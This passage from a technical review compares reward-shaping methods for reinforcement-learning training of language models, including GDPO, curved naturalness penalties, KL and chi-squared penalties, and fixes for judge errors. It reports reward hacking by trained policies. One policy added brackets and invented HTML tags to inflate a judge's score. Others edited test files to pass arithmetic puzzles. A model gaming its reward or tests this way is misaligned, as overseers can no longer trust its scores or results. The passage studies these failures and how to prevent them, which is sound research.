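GDPO did better than GRPO on both rewards in all three cases, although neither method raised AIME accuracy above that of the untrained models. The tool-use figures are averages of five runs. In that task, Liu and colleagues also tried keeping the summed reward without dividing by the standard deviation. The model reached 29.3 per cent accuracy but never learned the required format.

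Later comparisons are less favourable to GDPO. Hu and colleagues trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards. The average scores of GDPO and GRPO over four tests were within 0.2 percentage points of each other at three sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points at the largest.

Separate normalisation also doesn't make changing a reward's weight a reliable way to change the model's behaviour. On mathematics problems, halving the weight of the length reward hardly changed how often answers exceeded the limit under either method. Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that rewards short answers only when they are correct. With GDPO, the gate raised a seven-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but it also raised the share of answers over the limit from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

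### A fluency reward for image captions

Most of the rewards in the GDPO experiments take only two values, so they have no shape, since any curve through two points has the same effect as a straight line. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO to continuous scores, including one for naturalness, to train models that describe images. One reward is for the share of a caption's statements that are correct and useful, another is for covering the content of a reference caption, and the third, for language, is the average of a judge model's ratings of clarity, fluency and coherence.

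The table compares versions of a three-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a reader can answer questions from the caption alone, and CapArena compares captions head to head, which tends to favour fluent writing.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
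| Separate normalisation | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Summed, then normalised | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Separate, without the language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

With summed rewards, training made the model worse on all three tests. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the loss of information that Liu and colleagues describe. A gate in the language reward may also have contributed. It sets that reward to zero if the caption is less than half or more than twice as long as the reference, so one rollout of the wrong length can change the total far more than any difference in accuracy does. Separate normalisation would confine this effect to the language term. The paper reports no run with summed rewards but without the gate.

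The last row also supports including a naturalness term. Without it, captions became almost twice as long and scored slightly higher on information, but they lost far more comparisons.

Apart from the gate, the language reward is linear. The readability reward in *Decomposer* (Kim, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026), which uses GDPO to train a model that turns music files into editable programs, is also linear. A judge answers 12 yes/no questions about each program, and the reward is the share of favourable answers. Neither paper compares a curved naturalness term with a linear one.

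### How separate normalisation cancels a curve

A short derivation from GDPO's formula shows that normalising each reward separately would remove most of the quadratic penalty's effect, but none of these papers tests this.

Suppose the coherence scores in a group have an average of m and a standard deviation of s, and write each score as m + e. If the group is narrow, any smooth increasing curve f is almost straight across it:

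f(m + e) ≈ f(m) + f′(m) × e

Here f′(m) is the slope at the average. Subtracting the group's average reward removes f(m). The standard deviation of what remains is f′(m) × s, so the normalised coherence reward is

f′(m) × e / (f′(m) × s) = e / s

The slope cancels, so a steep penalty curve gives the same result as a gentle one. The final normalisation across the batch can't restore the slope, because it rescales every group by the same amount.

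For linear penalties, the cancellation is exact at any width. Ichihara and colleagues prove that shifting a reward or multiplying it by a positive number leaves the ranking of rollouts unchanged under separate normalisation. The two linear penalties that may have preceded Re-RIGHT's quadratic would therefore have the same effect for scores above the floor. A curved penalty keeps some of its effect because normalisation removes only linear changes to a reward, a point that *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes about a different transformation.

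What survives of the quadratic is easy to calculate. If D is the group's average deficit, the normalised reward is proportional to

e − (e² − s²) / (2D)

The second part is what remains of the curve's effect. For rollout D in the earlier example, it is about 4 per cent as large as e in group 2, where the average deficit is 0.30, and 24 per cent in group 1, where the average deficit is 0.05. The table gives the advantages for the same rollouts under separate normalisation, with weights of 2 and 1, before the batch-wide step.

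| Rollout | Raw score, either group | Quadratic, group 1 | Quadratic, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.51 | −1.75 | −1.55 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| C | +0.89 | +1.11 | +0.94 |
| D | +1.11 | +1.01 | +1.09 |

Under ordinary GRPO with the quadratic penalty, rollout D's advantage fell from +1.00 in group 1 to −1.69 in group 2. Under separate normalisation, it stays near +1 in both groups, even though D's coherence score in group 2 is 0.66, close to the floor. The policy would keep learning to use easier words as its text got worse, which the quadratic penalty was meant to prevent.

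The approximation is inaccurate if a group's scores are widely spread or fall on both sides of the floor. Even then, normalisation can remove the difference between a small failure and a large one. If seven rollouts score 0.90 and the eighth scores less, the eighth has a normalised coherence reward of −2.65 whether its score is 0.88 or 0.30. *GOPO* (2026) goes further by calculating advantages from the rank order of a single reward, spacing them evenly from 2 to −2. Ranking each term separately in this way would remove any effect of an increasing curve's shape.

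Ordinary GRPO cancels the slope in the same way when there is only one reward. This may partly explain why the sigmoid that Fu and colleagues tested made less difference with GRPO than with PPO. Re-RIGHT adds its three terms before normalising, so its quadratic keeps its effect. That could easily change with a switch to GDPO, which has an implementation for TRL, the software library used to train Re-RIGHT.

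Separate normalisation also enlarges small differences. If all eight rollouts score between 0.95 and 0.97, the quadratic penalty makes their coherence rewards almost equal, but dividing those rewards by their tiny standard deviation spreads them out again. Many of those differences will come from judge error. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the unavoidable noise in a GRPO update is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards, and the same should apply to each term that GDPO normalises.

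There are at least two ways to balance the terms and keep some of the curve's effect. One is to divide each reward by a fixed standard deviation, measured before training. Ichihara and colleagues tried this on translation, and it prevented reward hacking almost as well as normalising within each group. Dividing by a fixed number only changes the reward's weight, so a curve would keep its shape. However, a scale measured on one kind of text may not suit another.

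The other option is to reduce the weight of a score as it approaches its maximum. In *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), each normalised reward has its weight multiplied by

(1 − average score in the batch)^γ

for scores between 0 and 1. The exponent γ sets the strength of the effect, and at zero the method is the same as GDPO. It gave higher accuracy than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons on mathematics.

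With γ = 1, the weight on coherence would be proportional to the average deficit, just as the quadratic's slope is proportional to the deficit. The average deficit rose from 0.113 in Re-RIGHT's untrained model to 0.169 in its trained model, so the weight on coherence would rise by half. The weight on coverage would fall from 0.41 to 0.24, so coherence's weight relative to coverage would rise about 2.5-fold. The method would thus do much of what the quadratic is meant to do, but it responds to the batch average and not to each prompt. A group of bad A1 texts would get no extra weight on coherence if the rest of the batch read well.

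### The best policy under a KL penalty

The KL penalty adds another transformation, from reward to probability. As Lambert derives, the best policy gives each text the probability

original probability × exp(R / β) / Z

where R is the text's total reward, β is the penalty's coefficient and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to 1. Only the difference in reward matters when comparing two texts. If one earns ΔR more than the other, its odds against the other rise by a factor of exp(ΔR / β).

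Because of the exponential, even a moderate difference in reward can greatly change the odds of one text over another. On Re-RIGHT's published averages, the policy trained with the full reward was ahead of the one trained without coherence by 0.05 with the raw score and by 0.58 with the quadratic. With β = 0.1, a lead of 0.05 multiplies a text's odds by about 1.6, while a lead of 0.58 multiplies them by about 330.

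The shape of the coherence reward therefore determines how quickly a text's probability falls as its naturalness declines. The table compares texts with a perfect one that has the same original probability, coverage score and meaning score, again with β = 0.1.

| Coherence score | Raw score | Floored line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.007 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.004 |
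| 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

With a linear penalty, each lost point of coherence lowers the probability by the same percentage. With a quadratic penalty, the probability follows one side of a bell curve. It barely falls at first, then falls quickly, and stops falling once coherence drops below the floor.

These figures depend heavily on β. Re-RIGHT uses a coefficient of 0.002, and at that value even a lead of 0.05 would multiply the odds by about 72 billion. By the formula, the policy would then write almost nothing but the highest-scoring text for each prompt, although real training stops long before that point. If training did get that far, the order of the rewards would matter far more than the distances between them.

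GRPO follows the formula only approximately, even with a larger β. If every group had the same standard deviation s, dividing the rewards by s would have the same effect as multiplying β by s. In the two groups above, a β of 0.1 would act like 0.003 in one and 0.006 in the other. But s differs between prompts and changes during training, so no single β describes the result.

*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) derives the effect of normalisation on a pass/fail reward. If p is the probability of passing, ordinary reinforcement learning maximises p, whereas GRPO's expected update maximises 2 × arcsin(√p). Its slope is 2 when the policy passes half the time and about 10 when it passes once in a hundred attempts, so GRPO gives more weight to prompts with rare successes. The paper also shows that subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before normalising distorts the objective, because the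 usual derivation assumes an objective that is linear in the reward, and GRPO's is not.

Another reason is that the formula covers every possible text, while an update directly changes only the probabilities of texts the policy has just sampled. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a small model that completes the phrase "This man is a". Standard methods quickly made offensive completions less likely but then made little further progress, because the model rarely produced any to learn from. A steep penalty on very bad text likewise has little further effect once the policy rarely writes such text.

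### Other shapes for the penalty

The KL penalty is logarithmic, so each doubling of a text's probability adds the same amount to the penalty. The table compares it with two alternatives, before multiplication by a coefficient.

| New probability relative to the original | KL: log of the ratio | Half the squared log | Chi-squared: ratio − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | −1.39 | 0.96 | −0.75 |
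| The same | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 times | 1.39 | 0.96 | 3 |
| 16 times | 2.77 | 3.84 | 15 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 10.60 | 99 |

(The negative values are bonuses for individual texts. Averaged over everything the policy writes, neither KL nor chi-squared can be negative.)

Half the squared log resembles the quadratic coherence penalty, since it barely penalises small changes and penalises large ones increasingly heavily. However, its effect depends on where the training program applies it. If the program subtracts it from the reward, it acts as the table suggests. Many programs instead add it directly to the function that the optimiser differentiates. The penalty's derivative is the log itself multiplied by the derivative of the text's log-probability. Averaged over fresh rollouts, this is exactly the gradient of the ordinary KL penalty, so the quadratic shape disappears.

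DeepSeekMath's version of GRPO uses a different estimate of the KL penalty, q − log q − 1, where q is a token's original probability divided by its new one. If this estimate is differentiated directly, its derivative is 1 − q times the derivative of the token's log-probability. That factor is 0.75 for a token that has become four times as likely and 0.99 for one that has become 100 times as likely, compared with 1.39 and 4.61 for the ordinary KL penalty. The pressure against a word that the policy has begun to overuse therefore levels off as the word becomes more likely. *Right at My Level* gives the coefficient of its KL penalty but not the estimate it used.

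A chi-squared penalty grows with the ratio of new to original probability, whereas KL grows with the logarithm of that ratio, so chi-squared penalises large increases much more heavily. Under the best policy for a chi-squared penalty, among texts that keep some probability, the ratio rises linearly with the reward, by ΔR / (2β), rather than exponentially. With β = 0.1, if one text stays at its original probability, a text with a reward 0.05 higher becomes 1.25 times as likely as before, and one with a reward 0.58 higher becomes 3.9 times as likely. Under KL, these factors would be 1.6 and 330. Changing the reward's curve from linear to quadratic would therefore matter much less with a chi-squared penalty of the same coefficient.

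### Rare texts with very large reward errors

The KL penalty can leave a loophole because its logarithm grows slowly. Suppose the original model writes a certain worthless text once in a million attempts, and a faulty reward model gives that text a score of 10,000. If the policy learns to write it once in a thousand attempts, the average reward rises by about 10. The KL divergence rises by only about 0.006, because 99.9 per cent of the policy's output stays the same.

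Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. When reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they grow, some policies can reach any average reward while staying very close to the original model and being no more useful. When errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the KL penalty does improve the text. The researchers also tested existing reward models and found errors consistent with light tails.

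A chi-squared penalty narrows the loophole. In the example, the chi-squared divergence is about 1, roughly 170 times the KL divergence. More generally, the average reward can't rise by more than the standard deviation of the reward under the original model times the square root of the chi-squared divergence. If errors in the reward have finite variance, a policy with a small chi-squared divergence therefore can't gain unlimited reward from them.

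Re-RIGHT doesn't have this problem because its coherence score lies between 0 and 1 and its other terms are also bounded, so no single text can earn an enormous reward. The scores can still contain smaller errors, which the policy can exploit even without a heavy tail.

### Closeness to the original model

The KL penalty measures how probable a text is under two models, which is only loosely related to how well it reads.

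One reason is that the penalty is averaged over answers. Suppose a policy writes a kind of gibberish in 1 per cent of its answers, and the original model would have written it once in a billion. The KL divergence is about 0.15. With β = 0.1, the average penalty is 0.015 per answer, which is offset if the gibberish earns 1.5 more reward than ordinary text. At Re-RIGHT's coefficient, the difference needs to be only 0.03, equivalent to 1.5 points of coverage. This could explain why the text did not stay natural in the run without a coherence term, if that run had a KL penalty.

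The KL penalty for repetition can also be small. If the original model has a hundred equally likely ways to begin an answer and the policy always chooses the same one, the log of the ratio is 4.6. At a coefficient of 0.002, the penalty is 0.009, or less than half a point of coverage. Each answer may read well alone, but a learner who reads many of them will notice the repeated opening. Lambert explains that this form of KL divergence puts little weight on texts that the policy has stopped writing, so it does little to protect variety.

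The original model may also give repetitive text a high probability, as it did in Rita and colleagues' experiment. A policy can then repeat itself within an answer without moving far from the original model.

Lambert describes another way to preserve coherence, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, one of its early models trained on human feedback. OpenAI added a term to the training objective that rewarded the policy for assigning high probability to ordinary text from its original training data. This term keeps the policy close to existing writing, much of it human, and not just to another model's output, but it doesn't measure whether the policy's own answers read naturally.

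## When the naturalness score itself is wrong

Every curve discussed so far changes only how much reward a text earns for a given score from the judge. If the judge ranks a stilted text above a natural one, reshaping the reward leaves the stilted text ahead. Correcting the order requires information that isn't in the score.

### What a curve cannot change

An increasing curve keeps texts in the order of their scores, although it can tie them where it is flat.

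Two rewrites of the volcano sentence have the same vocabulary coverage: "The volcano opened and left the town under ash" and "Ash from the volcano covered the whole town." Most readers would prefer the second. Suppose the judge scores the first 0.85 and the second 0.80 because the first stays closer to the source.

| Coherence reward | "The volcano opened" | "Ash from the volcano" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
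| Raw score | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Floored line | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Quadratic | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.11 |
| Sigmoid centred on 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Capped at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |

Only the cap removes the error, and it does so by ignoring every difference above 0.8, including the correct ones. The size of the gap may not matter much. If a group held only these two rollouts and they tied on everything else, GRPO would give them advantages of +1 and −1 under each of the first four rewards, however large the gap.

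The size of the gap matters when the other terms differ. If the better sentence had four more points of coverage, worth 0.08, it would win with the raw score but still lose with the floored line, the quadratic and the sigmoid. But a smaller gap helps any text with easier words, even if the text is stilted.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy, which depends only on how it ranks texts, from the variance of its rewards, which depends on how far apart it scores the texts that the policy is likely to write. Tripling every reward multiplies the variance by nine and leaves the accuracy unchanged. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with a calibrated value between 0 and 1 that reflects where the text ranks among the original model's answers, and proves that applying any strictly increasing function to the rewards first does not change the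 result.

### How often judges get the order wrong

If a judge is too harsh overall but still ranks texts well, a penalty curve can compensate. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found both harshness and ranking errors in fluency ratings of 1,600 summaries. The median expert rating was a perfect 5 for 86 per cent of them. Gemma 3 matched the experts' rating for only 13 per cent of the summaries and Qwen 3.5 for 25 per cent. When the models disagreed with the experts, they usually gave lower scores.

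Those figures make the models' ranking look worse than it was. The rank correlation between the models' unrounded scores and the expert ratings (Kendall's tau-b) was 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen. Because so many expert ratings were tied, even a perfect ranking could reach only about 0.5. By a rough calculation, the models correctly ordered between three-quarters and four-fifths of the pairs that the experts rated differently. A curve could correct the models' harshness, but it would leave the remaining pairs in the wrong order.

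Errors can be much larger when a judge compares human writing with a model's. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. An uncalibrated Qwen judge compared drafts head-to-head for overall usefulness, and the resulting Elo ratings were 310 for the human drafts and 2,490 for GPT-5.2's. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people found human and machine stories largely indistinguishable in quality, but a judge model strongly favored the machine stories, even though the texts it received did not identify their source.

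People also disagree with each other. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared excerpts by expert writers with excerpts by prompted models. For writing quality, 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing favoured the human excerpts by odds of almost eight to one. A group of 516 college-educated general readers favoured the models by odds of 1.8 to one, and hardly agreed among themselves. A designer who wants to correct a judge's ranking must therefore first decide which readers' preferences it should match.

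One response is to keep the faulty score and steer training away from where it is most likely to be wrong. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that outputs which exploit the reward often lie on narrow peaks in it, so they penalise steep gradients during training. When a small model judged mathematics answers, a policy trained without regularisation learned to add brackets and invented HTML tags that raised its score, and its true accuracy ended at 20.7 per cent. Their method reached 41.0 per cent, compared with 24.2 per cent for a KL penalty. They warn that training could still settle on a broad region where the reward is wrong. Re-RIGHT's judge may mark down nearly every free rewrite, which could create such a region.

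### Penalties for habits that emerge in training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the original score and add deductions for bad habits as the policy acquires them. Their method, Dynalize, uses the reward

total reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of active penalties that apply

Suppose one reply scores 1.2 but shows two penalised habits, while another scores 0.9 and shows none. After the penalty, their totals are 0.2 and 0.9, so the second reply ranks higher.

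The list of penalties starts empty. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent rollouts with their scores, looks for flaws in the ones that training is reinforcing, and writes at most one new penalty. The model must find the flaw in rollouts for at least two different prompts, and a second check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. A smaller model checks every rollout against the whole list. A penalty is removed when no sampled rollout triggers it.

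The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on each of two tasks, replying to counselling clients and writing short stories. The table compares their method with training on the reward model alone. "Late" scores are averages over steps 150 to 200.

| Task and benchmark scale | Reward | Best benchmark score | Late benchmark score | Late reward model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
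| Counselling, 1 to 6 | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, 1 to 6 | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories, 0 to 100 | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories, 0 to 100 | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In both tasks, the policy with the higher reward model score did worse on the benchmark. In counselling, the two policies differed most on a scale for natural replies without repeated phrases or templates. Late in training, the policy trained on the reward model alone averaged 2.52 on this scale, down from a peak of 3.29, while the policy trained with penalties averaged 3.66.

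Many of the habits were harmless in a single text. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent, and almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic". A judge that reads one rollout at a time can't detect this repetition, but the model that writes the penalties can, because it reads many rollouts together.

Repairing the reward model was less effective. Baldo and colleagues used the discovered habits to build about 15,000 new preference pairs, added them to the original 30,000 or so, and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on test pairs barely changed, from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on the new model still improved and then deteriorated, but it developed mostly different habits.

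The penalties come from a language model, which may penalize good writing, and they can only target a habit after it has appeared. Checking every rollout also adds computation. The researchers did not compare their method with a flattening curve such as Fu and colleagues' sigmoid, which might have delayed some of the deterioration with less computation.

### Correcting a confidence score

The probability a language model assigns to a text is one of the oldest proxies for naturalness, but Rita and colleagues showed that maximising it produces repetition. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) explains why and proposes a correction, TCER.

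Suppose a frozen model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible next words, and the reward is the logarithm of the chosen word's probability. A policy that samples the words in those proportions gets an average reward of −0.90, while one that always chooses the first word gets −0.51. Because the average reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, some policy that always chooses the same word scores at least as high as any mixture. Replacing the logarithm with any other increasing function would still favour the most probable word.

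TCER brings in a second model. The researchers fine-tune a general model on good writing, freeze it, and compare each word's probability before fine-tuning (q) with its probability afterwards (p). The reward for a word is

log p + 3 × (1 − p)² × log(p / q)

The last factor is positive for words that fine-tuning made more likely. The middle factor shrinks the correction for words that are already highly predictable. The table applies the formula to the three words, with invented values of q.

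| Word | q, before fine-tuning | p, after fine-tuning | Confidence reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.7 | 0.6 | −0.51 | −0.58 |
| Distinctive | 0.1 | 0.3 | −1.20 | +0.41 |
| Unsuitable | 0.2 | 0.1 | −2.30 | −3.99 |

The distinctive word now comes first. The training program averages these rewards over a whole text and gives the average to GRPO. Each GRPO group also includes a reference text from the dataset.

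Wang and colleagues tested whether the correction improves the ranking of sentences within a text. Three judge models picked the best sentences in 10,000 outputs, and the researchers checked how many were also among the sentences with the highest rewards. The overlap was 20.7 per cent with the confidence reward and only 35.8 per cent with TCER, the corrected reward.

The gains in the trained models were moderate. On the literature and arts part of WritingBench, a test of writing in six fields, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 63.1 after fine-tuning, 64.6 after further training with the confidence reward and 67.8 with TCER. On a test of very long texts, the three scores were 83.1, 84.5 and 86.3. Using the correction without log p reduced the long-text score to 76.2, below that of the fine-tuned model. Comparing old and new probabilities evidently does not keep text coherent without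 the ordinary confidence score.

TCER also requires two frozen models during training, which ran on two graphics cards in addition to the main 16. The argument about mixtures applies to the corrected reward too, because each word in a given context still has a fixed value. The correction changes which word scores highest, but if a policy fully maximised the reward, with no KL penalty, varying the word choices would still not increase the reward. In the experiments, variety fell with both rewards, though more slowly with TCER than with the confidence reward.

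### A scorer that learns to recognise human writing

A reward can also change as the policy changes. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model, called a discriminator, alongside the policy to estimate the probability D that an output came from the human examples and not from the policy. The reward is D if the output passes a separate test of correctness or quality, and 0 if it fails.

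Retraining the discriminator makes overused features less rewarding. For an ideal discriminator that looks at a single feature,

D = h / (h + m)

where h is how often the feature appears in human texts and m is how often it appears in the policy's. Suppose 10 per cent of human stories have an ominous tone. While the policy uses that tone equally often, D is 0.5. If the policy's share rises to 50 per cent, D falls to 0.17 for the same kind of story. A fixed curve on a fixed judge's score would continue to give the story its original reward.

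The researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on 25,000 prompts from Reddit, each paired with a highly rated human story. As a separate test, a judge model chose between the policy's story and the human one. Their method raised the win rate against human stories from 2 to 22 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the judge's choice alone won slightly more often, but more than half of its stories were ominous and 30 per cent were overwritten, compared with almost none for the other methods. The discriminator kept the stories more varied and closer to the human ones in features such as genre, tone and pacing. A KL penalty preserved these features less well at every strength tested.

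Two other tasks can be scored without relying on a judge's taste. In repairing faulty programs, the method raised accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent and kept the edits about as small as human ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning tended to rewrite the whole program. On arithmetic puzzles where the policy could cheat by editing the test file, the method raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent. The policy cheated 1 per cent of the time, compared with more than 96 per cent under ordinary reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty.

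Training with a discriminator still requires choosing how to turn its score, D, into a reward. Damani and colleagues analysed four increasing functions of D and showed that each makes the policy minimise a different measure of distance from human text. The log-odds, log(D / (1 − D)), is negative when D is below 0.5, so a correct answer that looked machine-written would earn less than a wrong one. The square root of the odds is never negative but has no upper limit. The researchers chose D itself, which stays between 0 and 1, and did not report training runs with the alternatives.

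In program repair, it made little difference whether the two rewards were multiplied or added. In the puzzles, adding them left cheating worthwhile, because an output that passed the edited tests kept the reward for passing them even when the discriminator recognised it.

Training two models against each other is unstable. When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down. The researchers fixed this by instead giving the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another model. They also trained the discriminator on a mixture of old and new outputs and stopped updating it whenever its accuracy on the latest outputs reached 80 per cent. These measures reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

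Short descriptions would be a poor choice for text simplification. A summary of the passage would probably omit an awkward phrase such as "worked after a short time", so the discriminator could not detect it. The discriminator would need the full text as input, and it might then learn a shortcut again.

### Aiming for the score of human text

Rita and colleagues use human examples differently. For each prompt, the reward model scores both the policy's text and a human text, and the policy earns

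reward = −(score of the policy's text − score of the human text)²

This makes the goal a target score instead of the highest possible score. With a curve that flattens, the highest score still earns the highest reward or ties for it, whereas a target lowers the reward for scores above it. In the following example, the human text scores 2.

| Score of the policy's text | Sigmoid centred on 2 | Capped at 2 | Target of 2 |
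|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2 | −4 |

If a score of 4 comes only from hacked text, the target makes that text the worst of the three.

Re-RIGHT's quadratic has the same form above its floor, with the target fixed at a perfect score of 1. Suppose the judge would give a word-for-word copy 1 and a good human simplification 0.9, because the simplification departs from the source. Before the deduction for copying, Re-RIGHT's coherence reward would be 1 for the copy and 0.94 for the simplification. Moving the target to 0.9 would swap the two rewards.

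The researchers tested the method on their film-review task. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether each review was positive and whether a human had written it. The table shows the share of favourable verdicts.

| Reviews | Positive | Natural |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Untrained model | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Maximum reward, no KL penalty | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Maximum reward, KL coefficient 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
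| Maximum reward, KL coefficient 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Human target, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 0.68 |

The target prevented the collapse in naturalness, but a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient did slightly better. The target's main advantage is that the designer does not have to search for that coefficient. Similarly, when the researchers combined a preference score with a length score for summaries and set a target for each, they did not have to tune a weight between the two. The resulting summaries averaged 39.4 tokens, compared with 40.2 for the human summaries.

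Reaching the target does not guarantee natural text. In the experiment that rewarded probability, the target brought the average log-probability to −1.94 per token, almost the same as the −1.95 of human text. The judge still classed only 33 per cent of the model's texts as human-written, compared with 73 per cent of human texts. Maximising probability scored far worse, at 1 per cent, but sampling slightly less randomly from the untrained model also achieved 33 per cent. Two texts with the same score earn the same reward, even if one is natural and the other stilted.

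The method needs a human text for every training prompt, and the texts chosen set the standard. Using it for Re-RIGHT would require human-written simplifications at six levels in four languages. Rita and colleagues acknowledge that the policy will also reproduce biases in the human texts' scores. A discriminator similarly depends on its examples. For the arithmetic puzzles, these came from another AI model, which had cheated in a tenth of them.

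### Ratings from people and from models

None of these four studies of changed rewards reports human ratings of the trained models' text. People took part only earlier, for example by writing stories or supplying preferences for a reward model. The evidence that the text became more natural therefore comes from judge models, even though the problem is that judge models can rank text wrongly.

The studies reduced this risk to different degrees. Baldo and colleagues had the same model write the penalties and judge the results, then repeated the counselling evaluation with two judges from other companies. All three judges favoured the policy trained with penalties, by 0.45 to 0.64 points late in training. Damani and colleagues evaluated stories with a stronger judge than the one used in training. Wang and colleagues used commercial models as judges and listed possible bias as a limitation.

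Rita and colleagues were the most cautious about such ratings, which they consider useful mainly for detecting extreme failures. Their judge at first gave human texts very low scores, so they added a human example to its instructions for the encyclopedia and film tasks. In their summarisation task, which had no such example, the judge rated 94 per cent of the untrained model's summaries as natural but only 80 per cent of the human ones.

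Counts of repeated words, sizes of program edits and cheating rates are more reliable because they do not depend on a judge's taste, but they cover only particular faults. To find out whether a judge ranks simplifications correctly, people would have to compare pairs of rollouts without seeing the source. Fu and colleagues checked 200 pairs, which suggests that the comparison can be small, and a designer could do it before choosing a curve.
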